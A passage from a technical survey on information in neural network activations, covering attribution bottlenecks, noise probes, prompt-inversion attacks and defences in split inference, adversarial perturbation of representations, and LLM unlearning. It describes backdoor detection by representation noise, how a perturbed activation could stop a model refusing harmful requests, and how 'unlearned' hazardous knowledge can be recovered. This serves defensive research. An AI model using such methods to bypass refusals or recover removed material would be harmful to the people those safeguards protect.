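and the subtracted term can't be negative. If the feature is Gaussian and λ is 0.5 for every image, the average count is 0.64 bits, while the formula for Gaussian noise gives a true value of 0.5. The difference arises because mixing signal and noise equally halves the variance, while q keeps all of it. Correlated features inflate the count further, because the method adds their bits as if they were independent.

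These bits measure information about the features, not about the answer. Naming one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories takes at most 10 bits, but in one of Schulz and colleagues' examples, single pixels on the faces of two monkeys scored up to 3 bits each. Most of the total across pixels is presumably detail that the later layers need to work normally, rather than information about the category.

### What a score of zero bits means

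In the same picture, a tree scored close to zero, so the network can recognize the monkeys even when noise replaces almost everything it computed about the tree. Schulz and colleagues point out that the network might still use information from such a region when there is no noise.

A region with a low score may still hold information about the category. If a photograph contains two dogs, the optimal solution may be to keep one and replace the other with noise. The second dog then scores zero, even though it would have been enough for the classification by itself. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard evidence in this way.

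IBA's mask can also leak an image's class, because the search for that image's λ uses the class. Schulz and colleagues also trained a second network to predict λ from the activations alone. The table shows how often ResNet-50's top answer was correct; k is the number of activations in the layer.

| Price of a bit (β) | λ fitted to each image and its class | λ predicted from activations |
|---|---|---|
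| No bottleneck | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 1/k | 100% | 73.5% |
| 10/k | 98.4% | 66.0% |
| 100/k | 42.7% | 30.2% |

This leak causes the jump from 76 to 100 percent. Schulz and colleagues explain that the search suppresses evidence for wrong answers. The heatmap therefore shows which features are sufficient for a given answer, but the network may not have reached that answer on its own.

IBA did well compared with methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. In one test, Schulz and colleagues replaced square tiles of the image with a constant, once from the most to the least important and once in the opposite order, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. On ResNet-50, IBA scored 0.572, Integrated Gradients 0.401 and the absolute gradient 0.287. The best of the other methods, Guided Grad-CAM, scored 0.565. I wouldn't put any weight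 on such a small lead, because they tuned IBA on this test and ran the other methods with their published settings.

IBA's lead was larger on a test of whether the highest-scoring pixels fell inside a box around the object. For IBA, 62 percent of them did, compared with 47 percent for the best other method. But a network can also rely on the background, such as railway tracks when recognizing a train, so a heatmap that stays on the object isn't necessarily more accurate.

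### Bottlenecks at the input and in other models

IBA's heatmaps are blurry because they come from a middle layer with fewer locations than the image has pixels. Moving the bottleneck closer to the input sharpens them but makes the bit count less accurate, because the reference Gaussian treats features as independent and fits early layers poorly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) show this with a picture of a broom in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. As they moved IBA toward the first layer of the image network VGG-16, the overestimated bit count led the search to remove the broom itself.

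InputIBA first runs IBA at a deep layer. It then trains a noise mask for the input image so that the noisy images produce the same distribution at the deep layer as IBA's noisy features. Finally, it searches for a bottleneck on the input, using this mask as the reference instead of the independent Gaussian. One image takes 24 seconds on a graphics card.

InputIBA scored 0.476 and IBA 0.356 on how closely the heatmap fits the box around the object. Zhang and colleagues also erased the highest-ranked pixels of CIFAR-10 images and retrained the classifier. InputIBA's pixels mattered about as much as IBA's in this test, so the main gain is probably in resolution. The test also casts doubt on the box score, because Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method, fitted the boxes better than IBA did (0.421), but accuracy didn't fall until about 70 percent of its top-ranked pixels were erased.

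*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) applied IBA to BERT, where it beat two other methods in similar erasure tests on four datasets. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) used the same formula to find circuits in GPT-2. It gave each attention head, or each connection between components, its own λ and fitted them all together. The loss compares the noisy model's output with the original model's prediction. The heads that keep the highest λ form the circuit. All sentences in the task share the same λ values, so, unlike in IBA, the mask can't reveal the answer to a particular sentence. Bian and colleagues report smaller and more faithful circuits than earlier methods found for indirect object identification and for a task about comparing years.

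M2IB adapted IBA to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) later criticized this method. Its main criticisms are that M2IB's random noise makes the results vary from run to run, that the results depend heavily on β, and that a KL divergence can't show that a feature counts against a match, because it is never negative.

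Their alternative multiplies every feature by the same λ, adds noise, and then shrinks the noise variance to zero. This leaves λz, the original vector scaled down. The method raises λ from 0 to 1 and adds up each feature's contribution to the change in the matching score. These contributions can be negative.

Without noise, however, the method no longer restricts information, because scaling the vector by λ is reversible unless λ is exactly 0. The upper bound in Zhu and colleagues' proof is λ²‖z‖²/(2σ²) on average, which goes to infinity for every positive λ as the noise variance σ² goes to zero. The method is better understood as a gradient method applied to a middle layer.

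To test it, Zhu and colleagues kept only the highly scored parts of an image or text and measured how much the match dropped. On ImageNet, the drop was 0.90 for images and 0.42 for texts, compared with 1.16 and 2.60 for M2IB. But in their sweep over β, the penalty per bit, M2IB did better when β was lower. At β = 0.01, its drop for images was 0.84, smaller than the new method's, and it was also smaller on the other two datasets. The new method still did clearly better on texts.

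### Noise in the weights

*Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) adds noise to the weights instead of the activations. The noise has covariance cF⁻¹, where c is a small constant and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the network's output probabilities change when the weights change slightly. The less a weight affects the output, the more noise it gets.

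They define the effective information in a layer as

I(X;Z_n),

where Z_n is the layer's activations computed with the noisy weights. All the noisy networks behave in nearly the same way. Achille and colleagues reason that if a detail of the input doesn't survive in the activations of these networks, the original network wasn't using it.

This definition avoids infinite values and ties the result to sensitivity. With one input x, one weight w and one activation z, the Fisher information that the noisy activation carries about the input is approximately

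(dz/dx)² / (noise variance in z), where the noise variance in z is c(dz/dw)²/F.

Suppose an activation z rises by 2 when the input x rises by 1. If the noise in z has standard deviation 0.5, the Fisher information is 2²/0.5² = 16, and we can estimate x from z to within about 1/√16 = 0.25. If the standard deviation is 2, the Fisher information is 1 and the error grows to about 1. Effective information falls when the activation responds less to the input. It also falls when the output depends less on the exact weights, because the weights then get more noise.

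Achille and colleagues note that researchers can reconstruct an image from a classifier's last-layer activations in more detail than the classification requires. In their account, nothing forces the network to discard the extra detail, but the trained classifier can't access it. Effective information thus resembles usable information, in that it counts only what the network itself can use.

The experiments test the theory of information in the weights and don't directly measure effective information in activations. The noise is also small and random, whereas further training changes the weights in a chosen direction. Further training might therefore let the network use information that this definition counts as unused.

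### Small noise and stable outputs

Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ after every activation function in a trained network, without scaling down the signal. They run each image through the noisy network 1,000 times (100 times for ImageNet) and record how often the network predicts each class. The networks are image classifiers, mostly convolutional ones such as ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, plus one vision transformer, DeiT-Small.

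An image's "escape noise" is the smallest σ at which the network gives its original answer in no more than half of the runs. In one example, the network still mostly classified a typical photograph of a horse as "horse" at σ = 0.2, but had begun to classify an unusual one as "bird" or "airplane" at lower noise levels. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, escape noise was strongly correlated with two established measures of how regular an example is. One of these, the memorization score, measures how much a network's answer for an example depends on having seen that example in training. Estimating this score requires many trained networks, while measuring escape noise requires only one.

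Escape noise also fell steadily as Ren and colleagues randomized more of the training labels. A network that memorizes arbitrary labels has to divide its representation into small, irregular regions, so a small change to the representation can change the answer. Noise in the input or weights showed no such consistent trend. During training, escape noise stayed nearly level while confidence rose, so it is not simply a measure of confidence.

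Small noise is harder to define in a language model. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) examines how to detect whether a model's answer relies on its memory or on supplied text. Adding noise with a tenth of a layer's standard deviation lowered detection AUROC by 0.300 at layer 6 of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but by only 0.001 at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B.

Outlier coordinates may explain part of the contrast. If one of 5,120 coordinates is always 8,000 and the others vary by about 1, the standard deviation across the whole layer is about 112. A tenth of that is 11 times the normal variation of almost every coordinate. Researchers found a maximum of about 8,000 in a smaller Qwen2.5 model.

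If the output stays the same under small noise, the network is insensitive to small changes around that representation. The representation may still hold the information, and the network may depend on it completely. Suppose a coordinate is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and the later layers refuse with probability 1/(1 + e^(−10z)), where z is the coordinate's value.

| Test on a harmful request (z = 1) | Result |
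|---|---|
| Gradient of the refusal probability | 0.0005 |
| Noise of standard deviation 0.1 | Refuses 99.99% of the time |
| Noise of standard deviation 1 | Refuses about 84% of the time |
| Replacement with the average, 0 | Refuses 50% of the time |

The coordinate determines every reply, but the gradient and small noise both make it look irrelevant because its two values lie far apart, on flat parts of the curve. The output would be just as stable if the coordinate held no information or if later layers ignored it. Stronger noise or a mask shows whether the network depends on the coordinate, provided no other part of the network compensates. Researchers need a probe to find out whether an ignored coordinate holds information.

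Gradients describe a network's output only very close to one point, while masking makes a single large change. Murphy and Shrestha (2026) measure the effect of the changes in between in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*. Their method, Reveal-IG, starts with noise that has the usual spread of pixel values and gradually narrows it around the actual image. It assigns each pixel its share of the resulting change in the network's average output.

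Integrated Gradients also follows a path, but its path is a straight line of single images from a baseline to the input. In a test with two input features, Murphy and Shrestha moved a bump in the function around a circle, always far from the point they were explaining. Integrated Gradients' scores changed substantially when the bump crossed the line, while Reveal-IG's changed much less. Another method, SHAP, reveals each feature all at once, like removing a mask. Dividing that reveal into smaller steps moved SHAP's scores toward Reveal-IG's, so step size affects the explanation.

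Murphy and Shrestha also checked, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, whether the scores in a random set of pixels predict the effect of removing that set. On ResNet-50, the correlation was −0.004 for plain gradients, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.020 for Integrated Gradients. They report that Reveal-IG had the highest correlation by a wide margin.

### Large noise and the model's own biases

At high noise levels, Ren and colleagues found that the distribution of answers became practically the same for every image. They prove why this must happen in networks that use ReLU, the activation function that sets negative values to zero. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the part of the activations that comes from noise grows in proportion to σ. The remainder, which depends on the image, stays below a fixed limit. The final score of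 each class j is therefore

s_j = σu_j + e_j(x),

where u_j depends only on the random draw and the model, and e_j(x) never exceeds some constant C in size. Suppose that the leading class in u is ahead by δ. The image can change the gap between two classes by at most 2C, so the same class wins for every image once σ is above 2C/δ. With C = 10 and δ = 0.5, this happens at σ = 40.

Each run draws new noise, so the winning class still varies from run to run. In the limit, this variation doesn't depend on the image, so the winning class carries zero bits of information about it. The distribution of winning classes still reflects the model, because it shows how often the model outputs each class under noise. Replacing the whole layer with a constant would give only one answer.

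Adding noise to a representation can expose a backdoor, which an attacker creates by adding training examples with a hidden trigger and a chosen target class. The network behaves normally until the trigger appears. Ren and colleagues tested five kinds of attack. When they added large noise to the representation, the backdoored convolutional networks gave the attacker's target class in the vast majority of runs, even though no trigger was present, while clean networks spread their answers over many classes. Large noise in the input also made the answers independent of the image, but didn't concentrate them on the target class.

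Adding noise to only the early layers also gave sharply peaked answers, so a concentrated distribution doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. The test was less reliable on DeiT-Small, where the answers of backdoored models first concentrated on the target class and then partly spread out again as the noise grew.

APEX's strong noise and the matched noise that IBA uses at λ = 0 both remove the information, but IBA's noise keeps each feature within its usual range, while APEX's pushes activations far beyond their range in training. APEX therefore finds biases in how the network responds to extreme values. The network's predictions might be different with uninformative values in the usual range.

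## Does masking or perturbing activations protect them from an adversary?

An adversary may want to read activations to recover a private input, or to alter them slightly so that the network gives a wrong output. A defence against reading has to remove information about the input, because the adversary can always train a new model to read the activations. If the adversary alters the activations instead, the defence has to keep the information about the output in a form that the network's later layers can still use.

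### Activations sent to a server

Phones and other small devices can't run a large model alone. In collaborative inference, the device runs the first few layers and sends the activations to a server, which runs the rest. The user's text never leaves the device, but the server may be able to reconstruct it from the activations. Researchers call this attack prompt inversion when the input is text and model inversion more generally.

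Encrypting the connection keeps out eavesdroppers, but it doesn't protect the activations from the server, which has to decrypt them to use them and may be the adversary (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference*).

The target to hide is the input X, and the target to keep is the task output Y. These goals conflict, because the device computes the activations Z from X alone, and the data processing inequality then gives

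I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;X).

Any information that activations carry about the output is also information about the input. A classifier with ten possible answers could work with activations that carry only 3.3 bits, but a language model needs far more, because the next word can depend on almost anything in the prompt.

Running more layers on the device does little to protect the activations. Noorbakhsh and colleagues trained an attacker on undefended activations from LLaMA-2-7B, using medical text. The attacker recovered 84.7 percent of the tokens after layer 4 and 81.1 percent after layer 16. Liu and colleagues reconstructed images accurately even from the last layer of a small vision transformer. That layer holds one vector for the decision and 256 for patches of the image, and the patch vectors keep most of the detail.

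Liu and colleagues argue that splitting a network at a deeper layer makes its inputs harder to reconstruct only once the network starts to group images by class. If a network has no randomness and limited numerical precision, the mutual information I(X;Z) between the input X and the representation Z equals the entropy of Z. When all the vectors for one class lie close together, Z can hold little information beyond the class. Liu and colleagues therefore compute the average squared distance between each vector and its class average at each layer, and use it to decide where to split the network. Splitting there made the reconstruction error more than four times as large as splitting at a shallow layer. This method suits image classifiers, but a model that writes text has no small set of classes by which to group its vectors.

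### A new attacker recovers what the old one lost

Noorbakhsh and colleagues insert small trainable modules, called adapters, after each of the four layers on the device. They train the adapters against an adversary, a network with about 181 million parameters that sees the vector at one position and guesses the token there. The adversary takes three training steps for each step of the adapters. The adapters minimize

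(1 − λ) × next-token loss − λ × adversary's loss,

where λ sets the weight on privacy.

Adapters that add a small learned change to each vector reduced the share of tokens the adversary recovered to about 50 percent, but a new adversary trained from scratch on the same activations recovered more than 85 percent. Noorbakhsh and colleagues don't break these figures down by model or dataset. Such a change loses no information if it is one-to-one, so the adapters had only moved the information into a format that the first adversary couldn't decode. Testing this defence only against the adversary from training would have wrongly suggested that half of the tokens were safe.

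### Forcing the activations through a bottleneck

The main defence in the same paper replaces each vector instead of adding to it. An adapter compresses the 4,096 coordinates at a position to r coordinates, applies a nonlinear function and expands the result back to 4,096. Different vectors can then produce the same output, and when they do, no attacker can determine from that output alone which vector produced it.

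The table compares defences of LLaMA-2-7B against newly trained attackers. Each cell gives the share of tokens recovered, followed by the model's perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the next token. At a perplexity of 60, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely tokens. The bottleneck results (r = 256, λ = 0.5) come from a separate experiment with slightly different undefended figures. Small noise has a scale of 0.1, and large noise 0.5.

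| Defence | Airline reviews | Medical text | Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (bottleneck experiment) | 92.4% / 33.7 | 88.7% / 25.9 | 96.7% / 7.8 |
| Bottleneck | 63.4% / 90.1 | 53.7% / 60.1 | 53.8% / 11.9 |
| None (other defences) | 88.4% / 32.9 | 85.1% / 17.3 | 94.7% / 10.0 |
| Small Gaussian noise | 76.4% / 46.0 | 68.7% / 21.4 | 89.4% / 12.3 |
| Large Gaussian noise | 17.2% / 2,537 | 26.7% / 4,222 | 56.2% / 903 |
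| Small Laplace noise | 64.9% / 75.2 | 61.1% / 31.5 | 85.8% / 17.4 |
| Keeping 256 principal directions | 87.2% / 46.5 | 82.6% / 26.5 | 94.6% / 12.1 |

The bottleneck's protection mostly survives a new attacker. On medical text, the adversary from training recovered 51.0 percent of tokens and the new one 53.7 percent. The gap was larger on airline reviews, at 50.8 against 63.4 percent. (The paper's own comparison of defences lists the lower figures for the bottleneck, although it describes the attacker as newly trained.)

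The model's perplexity increased considerably, adding 1.4 bits of uncertainty per token on airline reviews, 1.2 on medical text and 0.6 on court cases. Raising λ to 0.9 lowered the new attacker's accuracy to between 34 and 39 percent, with perplexities of 96, 83 and 31. The adapters also made inference 6 to 8 percent slower.

Noorbakhsh and colleagues attribute the protection to the narrow bottleneck. They prove that it can pass at most r × log₂(2B/ε) bits per position, where r is the number of coordinates, B bounds each coordinate's size, and ε is the numerical precision. This limit is far too high to explain the protection. Even at one bit per coordinate, 256 coordinates hold 256 bits, while identifying one of the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA-2's vocabulary takes at most 15.

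The experiments also suggest that the bottleneck's width has little effect by itself. With r = 256 but λ = 0.1, the new attacker still recovered 91.5 percent of the tokens in airline reviews. Widening the bottleneck from 256 to 1,024 coordinates at λ = 0.5 changed the attacker's accuracy by less than five percentage points, and lowered it on airline reviews. As the last row of the table shows, keeping the 256 directions along which the activations vary most and masking the other 3,840 lowered the attacker's accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. The protection therefore seems to come from training the adapters to discard token identities, which the bottleneck makes possible but doesn't guarantee.

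Noise also removes information, but enough noise to stop the attacker ruins the model. At moderate noise levels, noise and the bottleneck are closer than the paper suggests. On airline reviews, Laplace noise let the attacker recover about as many tokens as the bottleneck did, with a lower perplexity. However, the paper's noise results are inconsistent, since another table gives 82.4 percent recovery for the same noise and dataset. On court cases, the bottleneck was clearly better.

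Noorbakhsh and colleagues also argue that the bottleneck protects the words that matter most. They count the 118 most frequent function words and punctuation marks as common and all other tokens as sensitive. At λ = 0.9 and r = 512, they report that the attacker recovered 88 to 99 percent of common tokens but only 54 to 58 percent of sensitive ones. These figures conflict with the main results for the same settings, in which a new attacker recovered 36 to 45 percent of all tokens, because the overall rate should fall between the rates for the two groups.

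Counting only exact token matches can also overstate privacy. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about patients with "Gangrene", and the attacker recovers a question about individuals with "gangrene". The paper counts "Gangrene" as protected, although the attacker has learned the medical condition.

### What Fano's inequality can guarantee

Testing attackers one at a time can't rule out a better one. Noorbakhsh and colleagues use Fano's inequality to derive a limit that applies to all of them. If the vocabulary has V equally likely tokens and Z̃ is what the server receives, then for the token X_j at position j,

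attacker's accuracy ≤ (I(Z̃;X_j) + 1) / log₂ V.

For LLaMA-2, log₂ V is about 15, so the defence would have to keep I(Z̃;X_j) at or below 6.5 bits to guarantee that no attacker recovers more than half of the tokens. If an attacker recovers 53.7 percent of tokens, the same inequality and assumption imply that the activations still hold at least 7 bits about each token, nearly half of the maximum.

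A guarantee needs an upper limit on the information, and training against an adversary doesn't provide one. The adversary is a probe, so its loss gives only a lower bound. The adapters reduce this bound, but the true value may be higher. The adversary also reads each position separately, so it can't combine the information about a token that attention has spread to later positions. Noorbakhsh and colleagues leave an adversary that uses the whole sequence to future work.

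The limit also depends on the assumption that tokens are equally likely. If nine prompts in ten were identical, an attacker could recover 90 percent of prompts without seeing any activations. The same paper derives a similar limit for recovering the entire prompt, but under that measure an attacker who gets all but one word right has failed.

### Hiding the reply as well as the prompt

In the set-up above, the server runs the model's last layer, so it sees the reply. *From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) studies an arrangement in which the device keeps the first four and last four layers and the server runs only the middle. The server then sees the activations that enter and leave its layers, but it doesn't see the prompt or the reply directly.

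The attacker has the original model, which was fine-tuned to make the device's private version. The attacker uses the original model's last layers to guess the reply and a small network trained on 50 examples to guess the prompt. It then adjusts both guesses until the original model's first layers produce activations close to the ones the attacker received.

Their defence, ADMI, has three parts. A bottleneck after the first layers adds random noise, and training penalizes an upper bound on how much information the noisy vector contains about the prompt. A second penalty pushes the device's last layers away from the original ones, so that the server can no longer decode the reply with its copy of the originals. An adapter on the device passes a summary of the noise-free activations to the last layers, so some of the information those layers need never goes through the server.

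The table shows results for Llama3-8B on questions about company finances. Reply quality measures how similar the replies are to reference answers. The other columns measure the overlap between the attacker's text and the true text on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Reply quality | Prompt recovered | Reply recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 | 0.873 | 0.893 |
| DP-Forward (noise) | 0.533 | 0.812 | 0.888 |
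| Sparsification | 0.527 | 0.550 | 0.748 |
| DualGuard | 0.510 | 0.032 | 0.860 |
| MID (information penalty) | 0.497 | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| ADMI | 0.515 | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Sparsification masks most of the transmitted coordinates, and Gu and colleagues tested masking rates between 90 and 99.5 percent. Masking did not reduce reply quality, but the attacker still recovered a good deal of both the prompt and the reply, so the remaining coordinates hold much of the information about each. DualGuard protects the prompt but leaves the reply almost fully exposed.

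ADMI gave the best or nearly the best protection in most of the nine combinations of model and dataset tested. The clearest exception was Qwen2.5-7B on general questions, where the attacker's score for the reply was 0.489, compared with 0.272 under MID. On the same questions, ADMI lowered the reply quality of Llama3.2-3B from 0.220 to 0.155. It also slowed text generation by 18 to 25 percent.

These attack scores are hard to compare with the results for the bottleneck adapters. Gu and colleagues give their attacker the original model and the fine-tuned middle layers, but not the device's fine-tuned layers. Pushing the last layers away from the originals defeats a reader that relies on the two being similar, but it doesn't in itself remove any information about the reply. A server that obtained some prompts and replies with their activations could train a new reader on them, and the experiment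 with residual adapters shows how much difference such training can make.

The penalty on the prompt has a firmer basis, because an upper bound on the information applies to every attacker. How much the penalty protects depends on the value it reaches by the end of training. Gu and colleagues describe the protection as empirical and judge it by attack scores.

### Wrecking the output without removing the information

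An adversary can cause a wrong output without destroying any information. Adding 0.02 to the third coordinate of the earlier vector (a, b, 0.01ab) stopped the network's fixed reader from recovering any of the bit, but a retrained linear reader still recovered all of it. An adversary can search for such changes.

The same kind of change could make a language model stop refusing harmful requests, but most of the measurements come from image classifiers. An attack on an image classifier usually uses the network's gradient to find the small change that increases its loss the most.

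### Estimates of information under attack

Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing*, consider an adversary who intercepts activations on their way from a device to a server and alters them. They compare this with altering the input image. Let X′ be the altered image and Z′ its representation, and let Z̃ be the representation that the adversary alters directly. Their theorem states that if both attacks cause the same "distortion", then

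I(Z′;Y) ≤ I(Z̃;Y),

so altering the input leaves less information about the label.

They define distortion as the information about the label that is missing from the representation compared with the image it came from. Equal distortion then means

I(X′;Y) − I(Z′;Y) = I(X;Y) − I(Z̃;Y).

The altered image can't hold more information about Y than the original, so I(X′;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), and the theorem follows. For example, suppose the original image holds 3.3 bits and the altered one 3.0. If each loses 1 bit on the way to the representation, Z′ holds 2.0 bits and Z̃ holds 2.3.

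The proof is correct given its assumptions, but we can conclude little from it about real attacks. For an attack on the image, the result allows for the information lost in the altered image in addition to the distortion, whereas it limits all the damage from a direct attack on the representation to the distortion alone. The proof also assumes that the adversary doesn't use the correct label to choose the change, although gradient attacks usually do.

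The experiment instead equalizes ε, the largest change to any single coordinate. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to 99.42 percent accuracy on the MNIST digits. They attacked either the image or the output of the second layer, then used five methods to estimate how much information about the digit remained. The table gives the weakest and strongest attacks. The estimates appear to be in natural units, in which the information about a label with ten equally common values is at most ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

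| Estimator | Image, ε = 0.01 | Image, ε = 0.10 | Representation, ε = 0.01 | Representation, ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINE (lower bound) | 2.01 | 1.19 | 2.08 | 1.62 |
| NWJ (lower bound) | 1.28 | 0.45 | 1.31 | 0.97 |
| CPC (lower bound) | 2.25 | 1.51 | 2.26 | 1.81 |
| CLUB (upper bound) | 9.88 | 8.61 | 9.88 | 8.77 |
| DoE (upper bound) | 27.44 | 5.08 | 27.88 | 21.17 |
| Accuracy | 98.68% | 1.22% | 98.89% | 20.58% |

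Zhang and colleagues consider the five estimates valid because they all show the same trend, but a shared trend doesn't show that their values are accurate. Every CLUB and DoE estimate exceeds 2.30, the maximum possible value, so these upper bounds rule nothing out. Some of the lower bounds are much too low. When the network classifies 98.68 percent of the digits correctly, Fano's inequality implies that the representation holds at least about 2.20 units, but the MINE estimate is 2.01 and the NWJ estimate is only 1.28.

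CPC is the only one of the five that fits this check. For the strongest attack on the image, it gives 1.51 units, about two-thirds of the maximum, while the network is right only 1.22 percent of the time, about an eighth as often as random guessing. So the attack seems to leave most of the information about the digit in place. Some of that information may come from the attack itself, if it used the correct label to choose each change.

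Accuracy was higher when the adversary altered the representation instead of the input, and Zhang and colleagues found the same on ImageNet. With ResNet-152 and ε = 0.003, a multi-step gradient attack succeeded on 88.1 percent of images at the input, 65.5 percent after the first block of layers, 43.1 percent after the third and 1.6 percent after the last. They conclude that deeper representations are more robust. But pixel values lie between 0 and 1, while activations have no fixed range, so the same ε can be a smaller change relative to a layer's normal variation. An experiment that scaled ε to each layer's variation would be more informative.

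Adding a 12-channel bottleneck to ResNet-152 made attacks on the representation less successful. Narrowing it to 3 channels lowered ordinary accuracy from 77.5 to 70.0 percent and generally made the network more vulnerable again.

### Representation vulnerability

If a representation survives an attack but its reader fails, a better reader could fix the problem. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, ask when no reader could. For a network g that turns an input X into a representation, they define its vulnerability as

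RV(g) = the largest value of I(X;g(X)) − I(X′;g(X′)),

where the adversary may move each input by up to ε to produce X′. This is the information about the input that the representation can lose under the worst attack, and it doesn't involve labels.

Their main theorem limits every classifier that reads the representation. With K equally common labels,

accuracy under attack ≤ (worst-case information + ln 2) / ln K,

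where the worst-case information is I(X;g(X)) − RV(g). The reason is that if an adversary can make very different inputs produce nearly the same representation, no classifier can tell them apart. High worst-case information is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because the surviving information may have nothing to do with the label.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, where K is 10. For ordinary networks, the estimated worst-case information in the last layer was close to zero, which limits accuracy under attack to about 30 percent. Their actual accuracy under attack was near zero. The highest estimate for an adversarially trained network was 1.08, which gives a limit of 77 percent, and the actual accuracy of such networks was about 50 percent.

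The accuracy of these limits depends on the information estimates. Zhu and colleagues used MINE, which gives a lower bound on the information. Geiger's analysis implies that the true value can be much larger in a network without randomness, in which case the true limit would also be higher. The definition is more useful as a training goal. Zhu and colleagues trained a network without labels to keep its worst-case information high, then trained a small classifier on its output.

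| Representation | Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| Standard | Adversarially trained | 29.8% | 15.1% |
| High worst-case information | Standard | 62.5% | 14.1% |
| High worst-case information | Adversarially trained | 52.3% | 31.5% |

Retraining only the reader improved accuracy under attack somewhat, but it halved ordinary accuracy. Changing the representation as well doubled accuracy under attack. Adversarially training the whole network with labels did better still, reaching 70.7 percent ordinary accuracy and 40.5 percent under attack, so the method doesn't replace full adversarial training.

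### Masking the features that attacks use

A simpler idea is to mask the parts of a representation that an attack changes most. *DeepCloak* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) attacks each training image, measures how much every feature before the final classification layer changes, and sums the changes over all the images. It then permanently sets the most sensitive features to zero, without retraining the network.

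On a 164-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, masking 1 percent of the 256 features raised accuracy under attack from 29.6 to 39.2 percent and lowered ordinary accuracy from 94.3 to 93.7 percent. Masking 1 percent of features raised accuracy under attack by only 0.8 points for a VGG network, 1.1 for a wide residual network and 0.2 for a small network trained on handwritten digits. Even masking 10 percent added no more than about 4 points.

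The mask only keeps the fixed classification layer from using a few unstable features, and an adversary who knows about the mask can target the remaining ones. Gao and colleagues used an attack that takes a single step along the gradient, which is weaker than attacks that take many. They don't report testing an adversary that adapts to the mask, so the gain may be partly due to the attack targeting features that the network no longer uses.

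*IB-RAR* (Xu, Perin and Picek, 2023) combines a mask with a modified training loss. The loss penalizes dependence between each layer and the input and rewards dependence between each layer and the label, using HSIC in place of mutual information to measure both. The mask removes the 5 percent of channels in the last convolutional layer that depend least on the label. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a ten-step gradient attack, without adversarial training.

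| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary training and mask | 0.16% | 0.00% |
| Information loss | 12.39% | 3.85% |
| Information loss and mask | 35.86% | 5.37% |

The mask barely improves an ordinary network's accuracy under attack. When the network is trained with the new loss, the mask adds 23 percentage points for VGG16 but only 1.5 for ResNet-18. The full method is also weaker than ordinary adversarial training, which gave VGG16 an accuracy of 42.5 percent under the same attack. Combining the full method with adversarial training raised this to 45.1 percent.

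Xu and colleagues tested an adaptive attack, in which the adversary knows the defence and attacks its full training loss for up to 100 steps. The attack lowered the accuracy of the defended network without adversarial training, but that network was still more robust than an ordinary one. The adaptive attack was no stronger than the standard one against networks that also had adversarial training.

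A defence can survive a gradient attack by making the gradient uninformative, while leaving the network just as easy to fool. For this reason, when Zhang and colleagues compared methods of compressing activations, they used attacks that need only the network's outputs instead of gradient attacks.

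## When a model stops giving an answer, is the information gone from its representations?

A language model can learn material that its developer later wants to remove, such as a person's private details, a copyrighted article or instructions for making a weapon. Training a new model without that text would solve the problem, but it is too expensive for a large model. Unlearning is a cheaper alternative in which the developer trains the existing model further to stop it from producing that material, while trying to preserve its other abilities. The forget set is the text to be unlearned, and the retain set is the text whose content the model should keep.

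Gradient difference trains the model to assign lower probability to the text it should forget (the forget set) and higher probability to the text it should keep (the retain set). NPO (negative preference optimization) treats the answers to be forgotten as ones the model should avoid. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the hidden states (the model's representations at each layer) toward random targets when the prompt is harmful. Researchers usually check the result by asking the model about the forgotten facts, which tests only what the model's output step does with the hidden states.

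### What would count as removal

The question "When was the World Health Organization founded?" doesn't contain the answer, 1948, so a model that knows the answer must get it from its weights. The mutual information between a hidden state and the right answer is a misleading measure of that knowledge. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the hidden state almost always identifies the prompt, and anyone with a list of the answers can then look up the right one. By this measure, the hidden state would hold full information about the date even if the model had never learned it.

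Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by imagining that the fact had been different. Let Y be the founding year, which could have been 1948 or 1949, let θ be the weights after training on text that gives this year, and let U be the unlearning procedure. The procedure removes the fact if

I(U(θ);Y) = 0,

which means that the unlearned weights would have been the same, apart from the randomness of training, whichever year was true.

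Nobody can train a large model on both histories, so Deeb and Roger instead split a set of unrelated facts into two groups, made the model unlearn both, retrained it on one group and tested it on the other. The retraining facts don't reveal the test facts, so any accuracy above guessing must come from information still in the weights. They used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing, mostly with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. With all three unlearning methods, the retrained model reached at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

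That result applies to facts the model learned in its original training. When Deeb and Roger taught the model invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them, two of the three methods kept recovery below 35 percent. Tests on recently added facts may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is. The popular TOFU benchmark is such a test, because researchers first fine-tune its facts about fictional authors into the model.

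### Two bounds

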